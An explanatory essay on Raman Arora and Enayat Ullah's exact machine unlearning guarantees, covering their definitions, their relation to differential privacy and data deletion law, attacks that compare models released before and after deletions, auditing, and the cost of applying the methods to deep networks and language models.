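# What Raman Arora's machine unlearning guarantees offer for trustworthy AI

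## What it means for a model to forget an example

Machine unlearning is the task of updating a trained machine-learning model so that chosen training examples no longer influence it. The need arises when people withdraw data they had agreed to share. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, reproduce an email from the UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records from half a million participants, about participants who had asked that researchers stop using their data. Deleting their rows from a file is easy, but it doesn't change the thousands of models that researchers have already trained on the Biobank's records. The leftover influence can matter because, as Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) note in *Descent-to-Delete*, one can extract information about particular training examples from models trained in standard ways.

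The obvious way to make a model forget an example is to train a new model on the remaining data. This works, but training a large model can take weeks, and for a large language model it can cost millions of dollars, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise Undo Button for AI Memory*. Requests may also arrive one by one, and a firm that retrains for each of them must repeat the whole process every time. Unlearning researchers look for cheaper ways to get the same result, and much of their work concerns what should count as the same result.

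Raman Arora, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, has two main papers on machine unlearning, both written with Enayat Ullah, his former doctoral student and now a research scientist at Meta. Tung Mai, Anup Rao and Ryan Rossi, researchers at Adobe, also worked on the earlier paper, *Machine Unlearning via Algorithmic Stability* (Ullah, Mai et al., 2021). It aims to bring a system's whole state to what it would have been without a user's data, using less computation than retraining. *From Adaptive Query Release to Machine Unlearning* (Ullah and Arora, 2023) seeks general design principles that cover whole families of learning algorithms instead of one problem at a time. Both papers cite the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and California's consumer privacy law as motivation, but they contain definitions and theorems, and whether meeting those definitions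 would satisfy either law is a separate question.

### Training, and why it is hard to undo

A model of the kind these papers study is a list of numbers, its weights, written $w$. A loss function $\ell(w; z)$ measures how badly the weights do on an example $z$. Gradient descent, the standard way to train, starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that lowers the average loss over the $n$ training examples:

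$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla \ell(w_t; z_i)$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the update subtracts it, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

Ullah and Arora use this formula to show why deleting an example is difficult. Suppose the last example, $z_n$, must be deleted. Correcting the first step is simple. One multiplies the stored average gradient by $n$, subtracts the gradient of $z_n$, divides by $n-1$, and takes the step again. But this gives slightly different weights, and the next step needs gradients at those new weights. The original run computed its gradients at the old weights, so from the second step on, the stored gradients no longer match the weights.

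A small case shows it. Let the model be a single number, let the loss be half the squared distance to each example, and let the examples be 1, 2 and 9. Starting from 0 with $\eta = 1/2$, the average gradient is −4 and the model moves to 2. Without the 9 the average gradient is −1.5 and the model moves to 0.75. The run's next gradients, taken at 2, are of no direct use at 0.75. (This particular loss is so simple that a shortcut exists anyway. Much earlier work on fast deletion stayed with problems that have such structure, linear regression and clustering among them.)

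Practical training is also random. Each step usually uses a small random batch of examples, and some methods add random noise. Training twice on the same data therefore gives two different models. It is best to think of a trained model as one draw from a probability distribution over possible models, and all the definitions below depend on this view.

The theorems also use the terms "convex" and "excess risk". A loss is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global minimum, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a worse one. Linear and logistic regression have convex losses, and deep networks do not. Excess risk is the difference between the learned model's expected loss and the best achievable loss. Empirical excess risk averages over the training examples, while population excess risk averages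 over the source they came from. The main 2021 theorem bounds the empirical version, and the 2023 theorems bound the population version. With $n$ examples, no method can in general get the population excess risk below about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an unlearning method that adds less error than that makes the model only a little worse.

### Exact unlearning

Let $A$ be a learning algorithm that takes a dataset $S$ and returns a model together with a stored state, meaning whatever the learner keeps to help with later deletions, such as batches, gradients and noise. Let $U$ be the procedure that handles a request to delete $z$. The pair satisfies exact unlearning if, for every dataset $S$, every example $z$ and every event $E$,

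$$P\big(A(S\setminus\{z\})\in E\big)=P\big(U(A(S),z)\in E\big).$$

The left side describes training that never involved $z$, and the right side describes training with $z$ followed by deletion. An event is any set of possible outcomes, such as "the third weight is positive" or "record 17 is in a stored batch". If the two sides agree on every event, someone who inspects the model and the stored state can do no better than guess which history produced them. Ginart and colleagues introduced this definition in 2019, and Ullah and colleagues extended it to cover added examples as well as deleted ones.

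Full retraining satisfies the definition trivially, so the challenge is to satisfy it with less computation. An algorithm that ignores its data, stores nothing and always returns the same weights does this, because both sides of the equation are 1 if $E$ contains those weights and 0 if it does not. Deletion is then exact and requires no computation, but the model is useless. The 2021 paper accounts for this case in its lower bounds, which use the error of a constant output as the trivial level that an algorithm has to beat. This case is also why the paper's main theorem has separate clauses for exactness, accuracy and running time, since exactness alone does not show that an algorithm is useful.

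Exact unlearning can leave a model's weights unchanged after a deletion. Suppose a hospital holds 100,000 records, trains on 1,000 of them picked at random, and stores the list of those it used. A patient then asks for deletion. If the patient's record is not on the list, the hospital erases it from the database and leaves the model alone. If it is on the list, the hospital replaces it with a random unused record and retrains on the new thousand. The resulting list is a uniformly random 1,000 of the remaining 99,999, just as in fresh training. Let $n$ be the number of records and $m$ the length of the list. Any given list without the patient arises directly with probability $1/\binom{n}{m}$ and through a swap with $m/(n-m)$ times that probability, and the sum is $1/\binom{n-1}{m}$. The hospital therefore satisfies exact unlearning, although a deletion has a 99% chance of leaving the weights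 unchanged.

In this example, the untouched model never learned from the deleted record. Some of Arora and Ullah's algorithms add noise during training, so even a model that did learn from the record can often be kept unchanged, because training without the record would have been about as likely to produce the same model. How often this works depends on total variation (TV) stability. The TV distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. An algorithm is ρ-TV stable if adding or removing one training example moves the distribution of its output by at most ρ in this distance. The smaller ρ is, the more often the model can stay unchanged after a deletion.

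This follows from defining the guarantee over distributions, though it may look like a loophole. No such guarantee could be given for an individual set of weights anyway. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed on standard models and datasets that one can take a record of training, find the batches containing the unwanted example, and replace them with batches that lack it but give almost the same gradient. The same weights then have two possible histories, one with the example and one without. The paper concludes that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, and that definitions based on closeness to a retrained model are incorrect. The first conclusion seems right. The second holds against definitions that compare one set of weights with another, but much less against the equation above, which already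 compares two algorithms.

One condition is that the person who requests a deletion chooses the example without regard to how training turned out. If someone could see the hospital's list and always asked for the deletion of its lowest-numbered record, the surviving list would tend to have higher numbers than a fresh one. Ginart and colleagues call deletion "robust" only if the procedure withstands such requests. Ullah and Arora assume that requests do not depend on the learning process.

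### Weak unlearning and the stored state

Weak unlearning, as Ullah and Arora define it, is the same equation restricted to events about the released model. The stored state is exempt.

A firm could retrain from scratch after a deletion but keep a copy of the deleted record $z$ in its saved files. The released model would have exactly the right distribution, so the firm would satisfy weak unlearning. It would fail exact unlearning, because the event "the stored state contains $z$" has probability 0 on the left of the equation and 1 on the right.

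The stored state can also keep an unintended trace of a deleted example. Ullah and Arora's 2023 paper includes a method for data that arrive and leave continually, in which new examples go to the end of a queue. The deletion procedure normally fills the gap with the last example in the queue, which leaves an order that fresh training would not have produced. The model's distribution is still correct, provided the order stays hidden. In return, adding examples takes little computation, and the number of retrainings grows only with the number of deletions. Ullah and Arora therefore claim only weak unlearning for this method.

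The main results use the stricter standard, which also covers the holder's own files, and the 2021 paper gives a reason. In data privacy the usual adversary is an outsider who queries the data, so the holder may keep secrets, but in unlearning the data's owner wants to limit the holder's own control. A guarantee that exempts the holder's files therefore fails to do much of what unlearning is for. Neel and colleagues, who allow a "secret state" in some of their algorithms, acknowledge that it requires more trust in the training system's security.

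An unlearning method that stores nothing beyond the model cannot always forget an example correctly, because ordinary training may discard information that a later deletion needs. Suppose the model is just the largest number in its dataset. The datasets {3, 9} and {7, 9} both give 9, but after 9 is deleted the correct models are 3 and 7, and nobody can tell which from the original model and the deleted example alone. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) uses this kind of ambiguity to prove lower bounds for several standard learning algorithms.

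### Approximate unlearning and differential privacy

The approximate version borrows its yardstick from differential privacy, a limit on how much one person's data can change the distribution of an algorithm's output. An algorithm is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example and any event $E$,

$$P(A(S)\in E)\le e^{\epsilon}\,P(A(S')\in E)+\delta.$$

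With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a negligible $\delta$, one person's data can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. With $\epsilon = 5$, it can make an outcome up to about 148 times as likely, which is a weak guarantee.

Approximate unlearning requires the same inequality to hold, in both directions, between the model after deletion and a model retrained without the example. When $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, this becomes weak unlearning. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) explain in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* why it isn't enough for the weights to be close to the retrained ones. In their example, a linear model starts with all weights at zero, and each training example affects only one weight. If a deletion leaves that weight tiny but not zero, the new model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who inspects the weights can still tell that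 the example was used in training. Their own method, for models such as logistic regression, moves most of the way to the retrained weights in one step and hides the remaining difference with random noise added to the loss during training.

Differential privacy and unlearning overlap but are distinct. If an algorithm is differentially private, its owner can answer a deletion request by leaving the model unchanged, which counts as approximate unlearning under the inequality above. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its examples and looks up the closest, offers no privacy but can delete an example perfectly by dropping it. Ginart and colleagues observe that even an operation that publishes the entire dataset could support deletion. A deletion guarantee covers only the model after the deletion, so an attacker who holds the models from before and after may learn from the difference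 whose data was deleted.

Leaving the model unchanged also becomes less adequate as deletion requests accumulate, because the privacy guarantee weakens with each additional person it has to cover. *Remember What You Want to Forget* (Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues, 2021) measures this by how many examples an algorithm can unlearn while staying accurate on unseen data. For convex losses and $d$ weights, differentially private learning in general guarantees on the order of $n/d^{1/2}$ deletions, while the paper's dedicated unlearning algorithm reaches $n/d^{1/4}$. With a million examples and 10,000 weights, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 deletions for differentially private learning and 100,000 for the dedicated algorithm. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) closed the remaining gap between the upper and lower bounds for methods based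 on differential privacy.

### The word "certified"

In the unlearning literature, "certified" deletion is mostly approximate, although in ordinary English the word suggests the strictest kind. Guo and colleagues defined "certified removal" with $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, and later writers applied the word to similar guarantees. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022) describes the guarantee of Neel and colleagues as $(\epsilon,\delta)$-certifiability, and *Hessian-Free Online Certified Unlearning* (2024) restates the definition of Sekhari and colleagues under the name "certified unlearning". Other labels can also mislead. Neel and colleagues call an algorithm "perfect" when its guarantee covers the whole internal state, even though the guarantee is approximate. Their "weak" and "strong" refer to how running time grows over a long series of requests and are unrelated to weak unlearning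 as Ullah and Arora use the term.

Arora's main theorems give the exact guarantee, with no $\epsilon$ or $\delta$, though an appendix to the 2021 paper treats an approximate method. Neel and colleagues fix the running time of each deletion and accept a small mismatch with retraining. Ullah and colleagues accept no mismatch, but their running time is random. Most deletions need little computation, some trigger a retraining, and the theorem bounds only the expected running time. They compared the two approaches at equal running time and found the approximate one more accurate only when its $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ were so large that the guarantee meant little, or when the number of requests was very large.

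## Does matching a retrained model satisfy deletion rights and content removal?

Ullah and Arora's theorems support only part of the argument a firm might make for using one of their algorithms to answer deletion requests. They support therationale that an algorithm matching the distribution of retraining produces a model as it would be if the unwanted data had never gone into it, which holds for some purposes but not others. They don't show that law and policy call for such a model, or that a firm has done its duty by running the algorithm.

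### What deletion law asks of a trained model

Article 17 of the GDPR, *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2016), lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data without undue delay. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)* lists exceptions to this right, including freedom of expression, legal obligations, scientific research and legal claims. Article 17 covers personal data and does not mention models, so it applies to a model only if the model itself contains personal data.

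In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data can count as anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that it depends on the model. Information about people in the training data can remain in the weights, and someone may be able to recover it. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of recovering such information, from the weights or through queries, is insignificant given all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use. National regulators decide case by case, based on the firm's documentation.

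The Board's test concerns what someone can extract from a model, while exact unlearning concerns the data used to train it, so a firm could pass the test without unlearning anything. If a firm trains a model on unlawfully processed data and then makes the model anonymous, in the Board's view the GDPR would not apply to the model's operation, provided that operation involves no personal data, and the unlawful training should not affect it. Exact unlearning largely protects the person who asks for deletion, since nobody can extract from the updated model what only the deleted record contained. But it does nothing for the people whose records stay, so it cannot make a model anonymous.

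Some regulators have come closer to a retraining standard. Draft guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, quoted in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021), warned in 2020 that erasure might be impossible without retraining the model or deleting it. Under the Board's opinion, according to Mondaq's *EDPB opinion on AI models and data protection compliance*, regulators can order a firm to erase the unlawfully processed data or, where proportionate, the whole dataset or the model. Whether Article 17 reaches trained models is still very much open to debate, according to *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), though machine-learning researchers often assume that it does. If that reading prevailed, exact unlearning would fit it well. A firm would still need the capacity for a full retraining within the legal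 deadline, even if it seldom used it, because the 2021 theorem bounds only the expected running time. California's law gives a business 45 days, extendable to 90.

The legal scholars Hutson, Whitney and Conrad are more sceptical. In *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article, they treat unlearning as a partial remedy, to be combined with collecting less data, differential privacy and oversight. They argue that traces of a person can remain even in a model that is statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one. For exact unlearning, this is true only in a limited sense. By definition, the updated model holds no trace of the deleted record, but it can still hold information about the person learned from other people's records. Comparing the old model with the new one can also reveal information about the person. Deletion alone prevents neither, so a law against either would have to regulate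 inference or publication.

US copyright law also mostly concerns a model's outputs. Courts usually ask whether an output is substantially similar to a protected work, and Bogen and colleagues report that courts have so far rejected the claim that models are themselves derivative works. However, the available remedies include destroying infringing material.

### What a series of models reveals

Suppose the law does require a model like a retrained one, in order to protect privacy. Outsiders often see the model both before and after a deletion. If a firm publishes the exact total of its salaries, and a new total after Alice deletes hers, anyone can subtract to find Alice's salary. Alice may accept that risk, but *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that her deletion can also expose people who never requested one. For example, if the salaries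 are 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60, the published median is 40. When Alice, who earns 60, deletes hers, the median becomes 30 (taking the lower of the two middle values), and she learns someone else's salary.

An exact median is hardly private even without deletions, as Cohen and colleagues concede, so their main theorem uses a task that an algorithm can solve privately if nobody deletes anything. The dataset holds secret records and some blank markers. The task is to approximately answer a group of counting questions about the secret records, and the number of markers determines which group. A single release can include enough noise to be differentially private. But an attacker who owns the markers can delete them one at a time, changing the group of questions each time, until the attacker has answers to all of them. Earlier work on reconstruction showed that someone with that many answers can rebuild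 almost the whole secret dataset, unless the errors are at least of order $\sqrt{n}$. The attacker needs more markers for larger datasets, but the number can grow arbitrarily slowly.

The attack works against any algorithm that solves this task from scratch after each deletion. The theorem thus shows that matching retraining does not by itself guarantee privacy. Cohen and colleagues designed the task to be vulnerable, so the attack is not evidence that an ordinary logistic regression leaks in this way. They also say that existing unlearning algorithms are not necessarily bad.

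Arora's algorithms offer some protection that the definition alone does not. They are ρ-TV stable, so removing one example shifts the model's distribution by at most ρ, and they retrain for only about a fraction ρ of deletion requests. After $k$ deletions, the chance that the published model has changed is therefore at most about $k\rho$. With ρ = 0.001 and ten deletions, an attacker has at least about a 99% chance of seeing the same model eleven times, which reveals hardly more than seeing it once. After a thousand deletions, $k\rho$ reaches 1 and the bound no longer gives any protection.

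Ullah and colleagues also note that their noisy algorithms are differentially private, which limits what anyone can learn about one person, but only from a single published model. Their algorithm that samples records without adding noise may not be differentially private. When a deletion triggers retraining, the algorithm keeps the earlier part of the old run, including its noise, and recomputes the rest. The old and new models therefore share randomness, and an observer with both might be able to cancel some of it out. The standard rules for adding up privacy losses across releases assume fresh noise each time, so they don't directly apply.

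The approximate method in the appendix to the 2021 paper comes closer to covering a series of deletion requests. It trains with differential privacy strict enough that the guarantee still holds for a group of 1/ρ people, leaves the model unchanged for that many requests, and then retrains just as strictly on the current data. With ρ = 0.01, the firm trains once per hundred requests, each time with a privacy budget of ε/100. The smaller budget reduces accuracy. For convex losses, the error is of order $\sqrt{d}/(n\rho\epsilon)$, up to logarithmic factors. With a million examples, 10,000 weights and ε = 1, and ignoring constants, the error is 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for a single private training at the full budget.

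Ullah and colleagues make no claim about what all the models from this scheme reveal together, but it can be roughly estimated. Each training uses fresh noise, so at worst the privacy budgets add up. After $k$ requests, there have been about $k\rho$ trainings at $\rho\epsilon$ each, for a total of $k\rho^2\epsilon$. For ρ = 0.01, the total is ε after 10,000 requests, which is still a respectable guarantee. After a million requests it is 100ε, which for ε = 1 is practically no protection. Sharper accounting slows this growth but does not stop it, so if a service handles requests for years, the guarantee eventually becomes too weak to be useful.

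Kaplan, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning as Private Retroactive Algorithms*, conclude that unlearning is data maintenance and not in itself a privacy question. They propose two separate requirements. The first is consistency, which means that two histories that leave the same surviving data from some moment on must lead to the same distribution of answers from then on. The second is differential privacy for the series of answers as a whole. Exact unlearning provides consistency, since a model and stored state with the right distribution will also behave correctly in future, but it does not provide differential privacy.

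For histograms, clustering, and sums and similar statistics, Kaplan and colleagues achieve both privacy and consistency with essentially the same error as privacy alone. Even for a private running count, that error must grow with the length of the series. For some tasks, consistency adds more error. A private algorithm that counts distinct items can have a small error on easy data, but one that is also consistent must have a large error even on that data.

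Cohen and colleagues suggest a weaker aim of protecting only the people who stay. An observer may learn the deleted records, but nothing more about the remaining data than the first release and those records already reveal. A firm that publishes a sum can meet this standard by adding noise once and then subtracting each deleted value exactly, and the error does not grow with the number of deletions. The appendix scheme also meets it between trainings, because it publishes nothing new. It is unclear whether Arora's exact algorithms meet it when they retrain.

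### Requests that depend on the published model

Ullah and Arora assume that deletion requests do not depend on how training turned out. This may not hold in practice, since people may ask for deletion because of what a model reveals about them. Gupta and colleagues imagine security researchers publishing an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, many of whom then ask for their data to be deleted.

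Gupta and colleagues showed, in theory and in experiments on three image datasets, that guarantees relying on randomness drawn during training can fail when deletion requests are chosen in response to a model's output. They studied SISA, which splits the data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one of them. SISA deletes perfectly when requests are independent of the models, but when requests depended on its output, the resulting models differed clearly from retrained ones. Arora's algorithms also draw their batches and noise during training, so the same concern applies to them.

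Gupta and colleagues propose publishing only information that is differentially private with respect to the algorithm's random choices, rather than its training data. Any guarantee for independent requests then extends to dependent ones, with somewhat worse parameters. In their construction, the firm publishes privately aggregated predictions from many models. Arora's method would have to change substantially to do this, because its noise protects the data, but the published weights depend directly on that noise and may reveal a good deal about it. Applying Gupta and colleagues' theorem also turns an exact guarantee into an approximate one.

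### Content that a retrained model can still produce

People also propose unlearning as a way to stop models from producing copyrighted characters, private facts or dangerous instructions, but even full retraining may not achieve this. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons images. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, so it is already the model that deleting such pictures would ideally produce. The data do include personal photographs in which the character appears, and the prompt "Mickey Mouse" still produces recognisable likenesses.

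A model can also infer information about people after their data is deleted. If a model is trained without one patient's records but with those of many similar patients, a user who enters that patient's age and address may still get a good guess about their health, even though the deletion was exact. Exact deletion may also fail to remove dangerous knowledge that a model can piece together from ordinary chemistry or biology, because there may be no particular set of examples whose removal would eliminate it.

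The operator also has to decide which examples to delete, and the theorems take that list as given. Removing every official picture of Spider-Man leaves photographs of people in Halloween costumes, while removing everything related to spiders, comics or the colours red and blue would delete much else. Bogen and colleagues similarly ask whether a person's request to delete their photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures in which the person stands in the background. Even a clear target can be hard to find. Gray and Smith (2025) note in *Technologist Roundtable*, a summary of a meeting between researchers and data protection regulators, that people write the same address in many ways. A firm could train a classifier to find every passage of one Harry Potter book in its data, but doing so for every protected book may not be feasible. If the search misses a copy, the algorithm will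 match a model retrained on data that still includes that copy.

The experts at that meeting agreed that the word "exact" can mislead, because it describes how well the algorithm deletes the listed examples, and a complaint about outputs may concern much more than the list. If the complaint is that data was used without consent, though, the list may be all that matters. Bogen and colleagues accept that deletion can then suffice even if the model still makes inferences about the person, provided those inferences rest on properly obtained data.

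### Deleting many examples at once

Content removal tends to involve long lists, and stability saves less computation as the list grows. If removing one example moves the model's distribution by at most $\rho$, removing $k$ moves it by at most $k\rho$. The 2021 paper's bound is $2k\rho$ if a new example replaces each deleted one. The distance between two distributions is never more than 1, so with $\rho = 0.001$ the bound becomes uninformative at 1,000 deletions, or at 500 replacements, and the firm must expect to retrain. The deletion is still exact, and one retraining can handle the whole list, but the method no longer has a proven advantage over simply retraining from scratch.

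A smaller ρ would extend the range but reduce accuracy. The main 2021 theorem gives two error bounds, one of which is of order $1/\sqrt{\rho n}$. With ten million examples, ρ = 0.001 gives a bound of about 0.01, ignoring constants. To keep the chance of retraining near 10% for a list of 10,000 examples, the firm would need ρ = 0.00001, which raises the bound to about 0.1. These algorithms therefore suit occasional individual requests much better than the removal of an author's works or a whole subject.

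Firms could instead save up requests for the next scheduled retraining, but Gray and Smith report doubts about this too. Removing a lot of data at once may make the model worse, and developers may retrain mature models from scratch less often.

### Checking that a firm has deleted anything

All of this assumes that the firm ran the algorithm. Thudi and colleagues showed that the same weights can arise with or without a given example, and concluded that an audit has to examine the algorithm and not the model. Arora's approach illustrates the difficulty because an unchanged model is usually the correct result. If the hospital's algorithm leaves the weights alone 99% of the time, an outsider who sees the same model after one request can't tell whether the hospital processed the request or ignored it.

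An outsider can learn a little more over many requests. The chance that 500 deletions all miss the hospital's list is below 1%, so it would be suspicious if the weights never changed. But a dishonest hospital could pass this check by retraining on the full data at about the right rate.

*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) offers a more systematic test. The auditor divides some of the data into batches, picks about half of them at random, and trains a model on these and the rest of the data. The algorithm then deletes the chosen batches, and the auditor tries to guess which ones they were from the updated model alone. If the auditor guesses correctly over several runs more often than the claimed ε would allow, this shows that the claim is false.

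On image and text data, the audit found only very small lower bounds on ε for methods with a proven guarantee. For methods without one, such as further training on the remaining data, the lower bounds often exceeded 50 or 60. An ε of 50 would let a deletion change the odds of some outcome by a factor of more than $10^{21}$, so it provides no meaningful guarantee in practice.

The test can refute a guarantee but cannot prove that deletion happened. An exact algorithm is supposed to have ε = 0, so any reliably positive lower bound on ε would refute the guarantee, but failure to find one might only mean that the auditor guessed badly. The auditor must also run the training and deletion procedures repeatedly and know the initial weights and the order of the data, which an ordinary customer cannot do. And because the test uses only the updated model, it cannot detect a deleted record that remains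 in the firm's stored state.

A sound algorithm also doesn't show that the firm applied it to a particular person's request. In some proposed checks, users plant a distinctive pattern in their own data and look for its effects after deletion, but Sarmasarkar and colleagues cite work showing that a dishonest provider can get around them. An inspector inside the firm could check more reliably by replaying a deletion from the stored batches and noise. But this requires the state from before the deletion, which the firm must destroy under exact unlearning, so the inspector would have to be present during the deletion.

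## Deep networks, language models and later uses of the method

Ullah and colleagues proved their accuracy bounds for convex losses, but they say their unlearning procedures also apply to non-convex problems such as training deep networks. Unlearning is still exact for deep networks, and the bound on running time still holds under a condition, but the accuracy bounds do not carry over.

### What carries over from the convex case

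The 2021 paper has two main algorithms, one that relies on sampling alone and one that also adds noise. Both train on small random batches and save a record of each step. The sampling algorithm, which adds no noise, responds to a deletion by rerunning training from the first step that used the deleted example, or does nothing if no step used it. The noisy algorithm adds Gaussian noise to every gradient. After a deletion, it replaces the example with another chosen at random in each batch that contained it, and tests whether the old noisy gradient is also a plausible draw for the new batch. It keeps the step if the test succeeds, and otherwise corrects the step and reruns everything after it.

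Unlearning can be exact whatever the shape of the training loss, as long as the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per example. The algorithm can then swap an example by subtracting one gradient and adding another. Deep networks usually have such a loss, but those with batch normalisation don't, because they rescale each example using the others in its batch, so the subtraction doesn't work.

For the sampling algorithm, the chance that one deletion causes a rerun is at most $Tm/n$ for any loss, where $T$ is the number of steps, $m$ the batch size and $n$ the number of examples. The noisy algorithm's bound also requires a limit $G$ on the length of each example's gradient, since an extreme example could otherwise shift a step by more than the noise can mask. Developers can enforce the limit by clipping (shrinking any gradient longer than $G$), as many already do in deep learning. Without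 clipping, deletion is still exact, and Ullah and colleagues point out that it also takes little computation unless the deleted example has an unusually large gradient. In differentially private training, however, the guarantee itself depends on the limit.

The accuracy bound requires convexity, and no other bound replaces it for deep networks. Exact deletion ensures that the updated model is as good as one retrained with the same algorithm. Developers have to find out by experiment whether that algorithm trains a good network.

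### The cost for a language model

A rough calculation from these formulas, which Ullah and colleagues do not make, suggests that the main obstacle for large language models is the amount of retraining. Suppose a developer trains a model in a single pass, so that each document appears in exactly one batch. Then $Tm/n = 1$, and every deletion triggers a rerun from the point where the document appeared. A random document appears on average halfway through, so deleting it means repeating an average of half the training run. If the developer deletes nine random documents together, the earliest appears on average a tenth of the way through, so the developer has to repeat an average of 90% of the run.

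The 2021 algorithm draws each batch independently, so a run of this length would leave out about 37% of the documents by chance. This reduces the average rerun for a single deletion from 50% to 37% of training, but the average for deleting nine documents is still 89%. Like the hospital in the earlier example, the developer could make reruns rare by training on a random 1% of the documents, but would then lose the benefit of the other 99%.

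The noisy algorithm can avoid some reruns even when training did use the document. It adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma = 8\sqrt{T}\,G/(n\rho)$ to each weight's gradient, and one deletion then causes a rerun with probability at most $\rho\sqrt{T}/4$. If the developer wants this probability to be $p$, the two formulas combine to

$$\sigma = \frac{2TG}{np}.$$

Suppose a model with ten billion weights is trained on a billion documents for a million steps, with $p = 1\%$. Then $\sigma = 0.2\,G$, where $G$ is the length of the longest gradient that clipping allows. Each step would add noise to all $d$ weights, so the noise would have a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, or 20,000 times $G$.

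Some of this noise cancels out over many steps, but even if all million gradients pointed in the same direction, the accumulated noise would still be about 20 times as long as the accumulated gradients. Accepting more reruns doesn't solve this either. At $p = 100\%$, where the algorithm has no proven saving, the noise at each step would still be 200 times $G$. The noise's length may overstate the harm, since the noise along any single direction is only $0.2\,G$ and a network's loss may hardly change in most directions. Still, it would take an experiment to show that a language model can learn anything under these conditions. Small models need much less noise. With 1,000 weights, a million examples, 1,000 steps and $p = 10\%$, the noise is only about 0.6 times $G$.

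Storage is also a problem. In an appendix, Ullah and colleagues estimate that the noisy algorithm stores on the order of $T\cdot\max(m,d)$ numbers, because it saves the weights at every step. For the language model above, this is $10^{16}$ numbers, or 20 petabytes at two bytes each. The sampling algorithm needs only about $Tm + d$ numbers if it reruns training from the beginning whenever a deleted example was used, but in a single-pass run this means full retraining every time. A developer could compromise by saving the weights at a hundred evenly spaced points, which would take about two terabytes and lengthen each rerun by at most 1% of training.

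### Other routes to unlearning in neural networks

In *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025) give up exact unlearning in return for an $(\epsilon,\delta)$ guarantee that holds for any network. Their main method first shrinks the trained weights to a fixed maximum length if they exceed it, which limits how much a model trained with the unwanted data can differ from one trained without it. It then fine-tunes on the remaining data with clipped gradients and added noise, and each noisy step makes the two models harder to tell apart. After enough steps to meet the guarantee, it continues with ordinary fine-tuning to restore accuracy.

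The proof does not assume convexity or smoothness. The required noise does not depend on the number of deletions, whereas the retraining bound for Arora's algorithms grows with each deletion. But the guarantee compares the result with a model that was trained without the unwanted data and then put through the same noisy procedure, rather than with retraining alone.

In experiments, Koloskova and colleagues deleted a random 10% of the data, with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with 20,000 weights reached 40% accuracy after 10 passes over the data, compared with 18 for retraining, and 50% after 23 passes, compared with 30. They also tested ResNet-18, a larger network already trained on public images, and applied unlearning only to a small network placed on top of it. This saved about 10% on CIFAR-10. On the harder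 CIFAR-100, the method took 32 passes to reach 60% accuracy, and retraining took 34.

It is unclear how much of the saving comes from the original model. In one run that Koloskova and colleagues plot, the settings halve the weights at each of 30 noisy steps, which shrinks the original weights by a factor of about a billion. Accuracy fell to almost zero and then recovered within about one pass over the data. They take this as a sign that useful information survived, but after so much shrinking, the noisy steps may mostly have provided a good starting point for new training. They also acknowledge that the method becomes harder to use as the number of weights grows. Arora's noisy algorithm has the same difficulty with language models.

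Accepting an approximate guarantee may not improve accuracy much either. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, worked out the best achievable accuracy for losses that curve upward at some minimum rate in every direction. If a request removes $m$ of $n$ examples, retraining has a population excess risk of order $1/n + (m/n)^2$, and the second term matters only when $m$ is larger than about $\sqrt{n}$. The best approximate method multiplies that second term by $e^{-2\epsilon/(d+2)}$. With $\epsilon = 1$ and $d = 4{,}000$ weights, this reduces it by only 0.05%. A large improvement would require an $\epsilon$ much greater than the number of weights, which would make the guarantee practically worthless. The result doesn't cover deep networks, but it suggests that approximate unlearning is attractive mainly because it saves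 computation and storage.

Exact unlearning can also be limited to the data used to adapt a pretrained language model to a task. Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues pursue this in *Fast Exact Unlearning of Fine-Tuning Data for LLMs* (2025). An earlier preprint by the same four researchers, *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning* (2024), concerns models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. These examples never change the weights, so deleting one only requires removing it from the prompt and redoing any selection of examples that depended on it. This is far easier than undoing a training run, but it doesn't unlearn any of the model's original training data.

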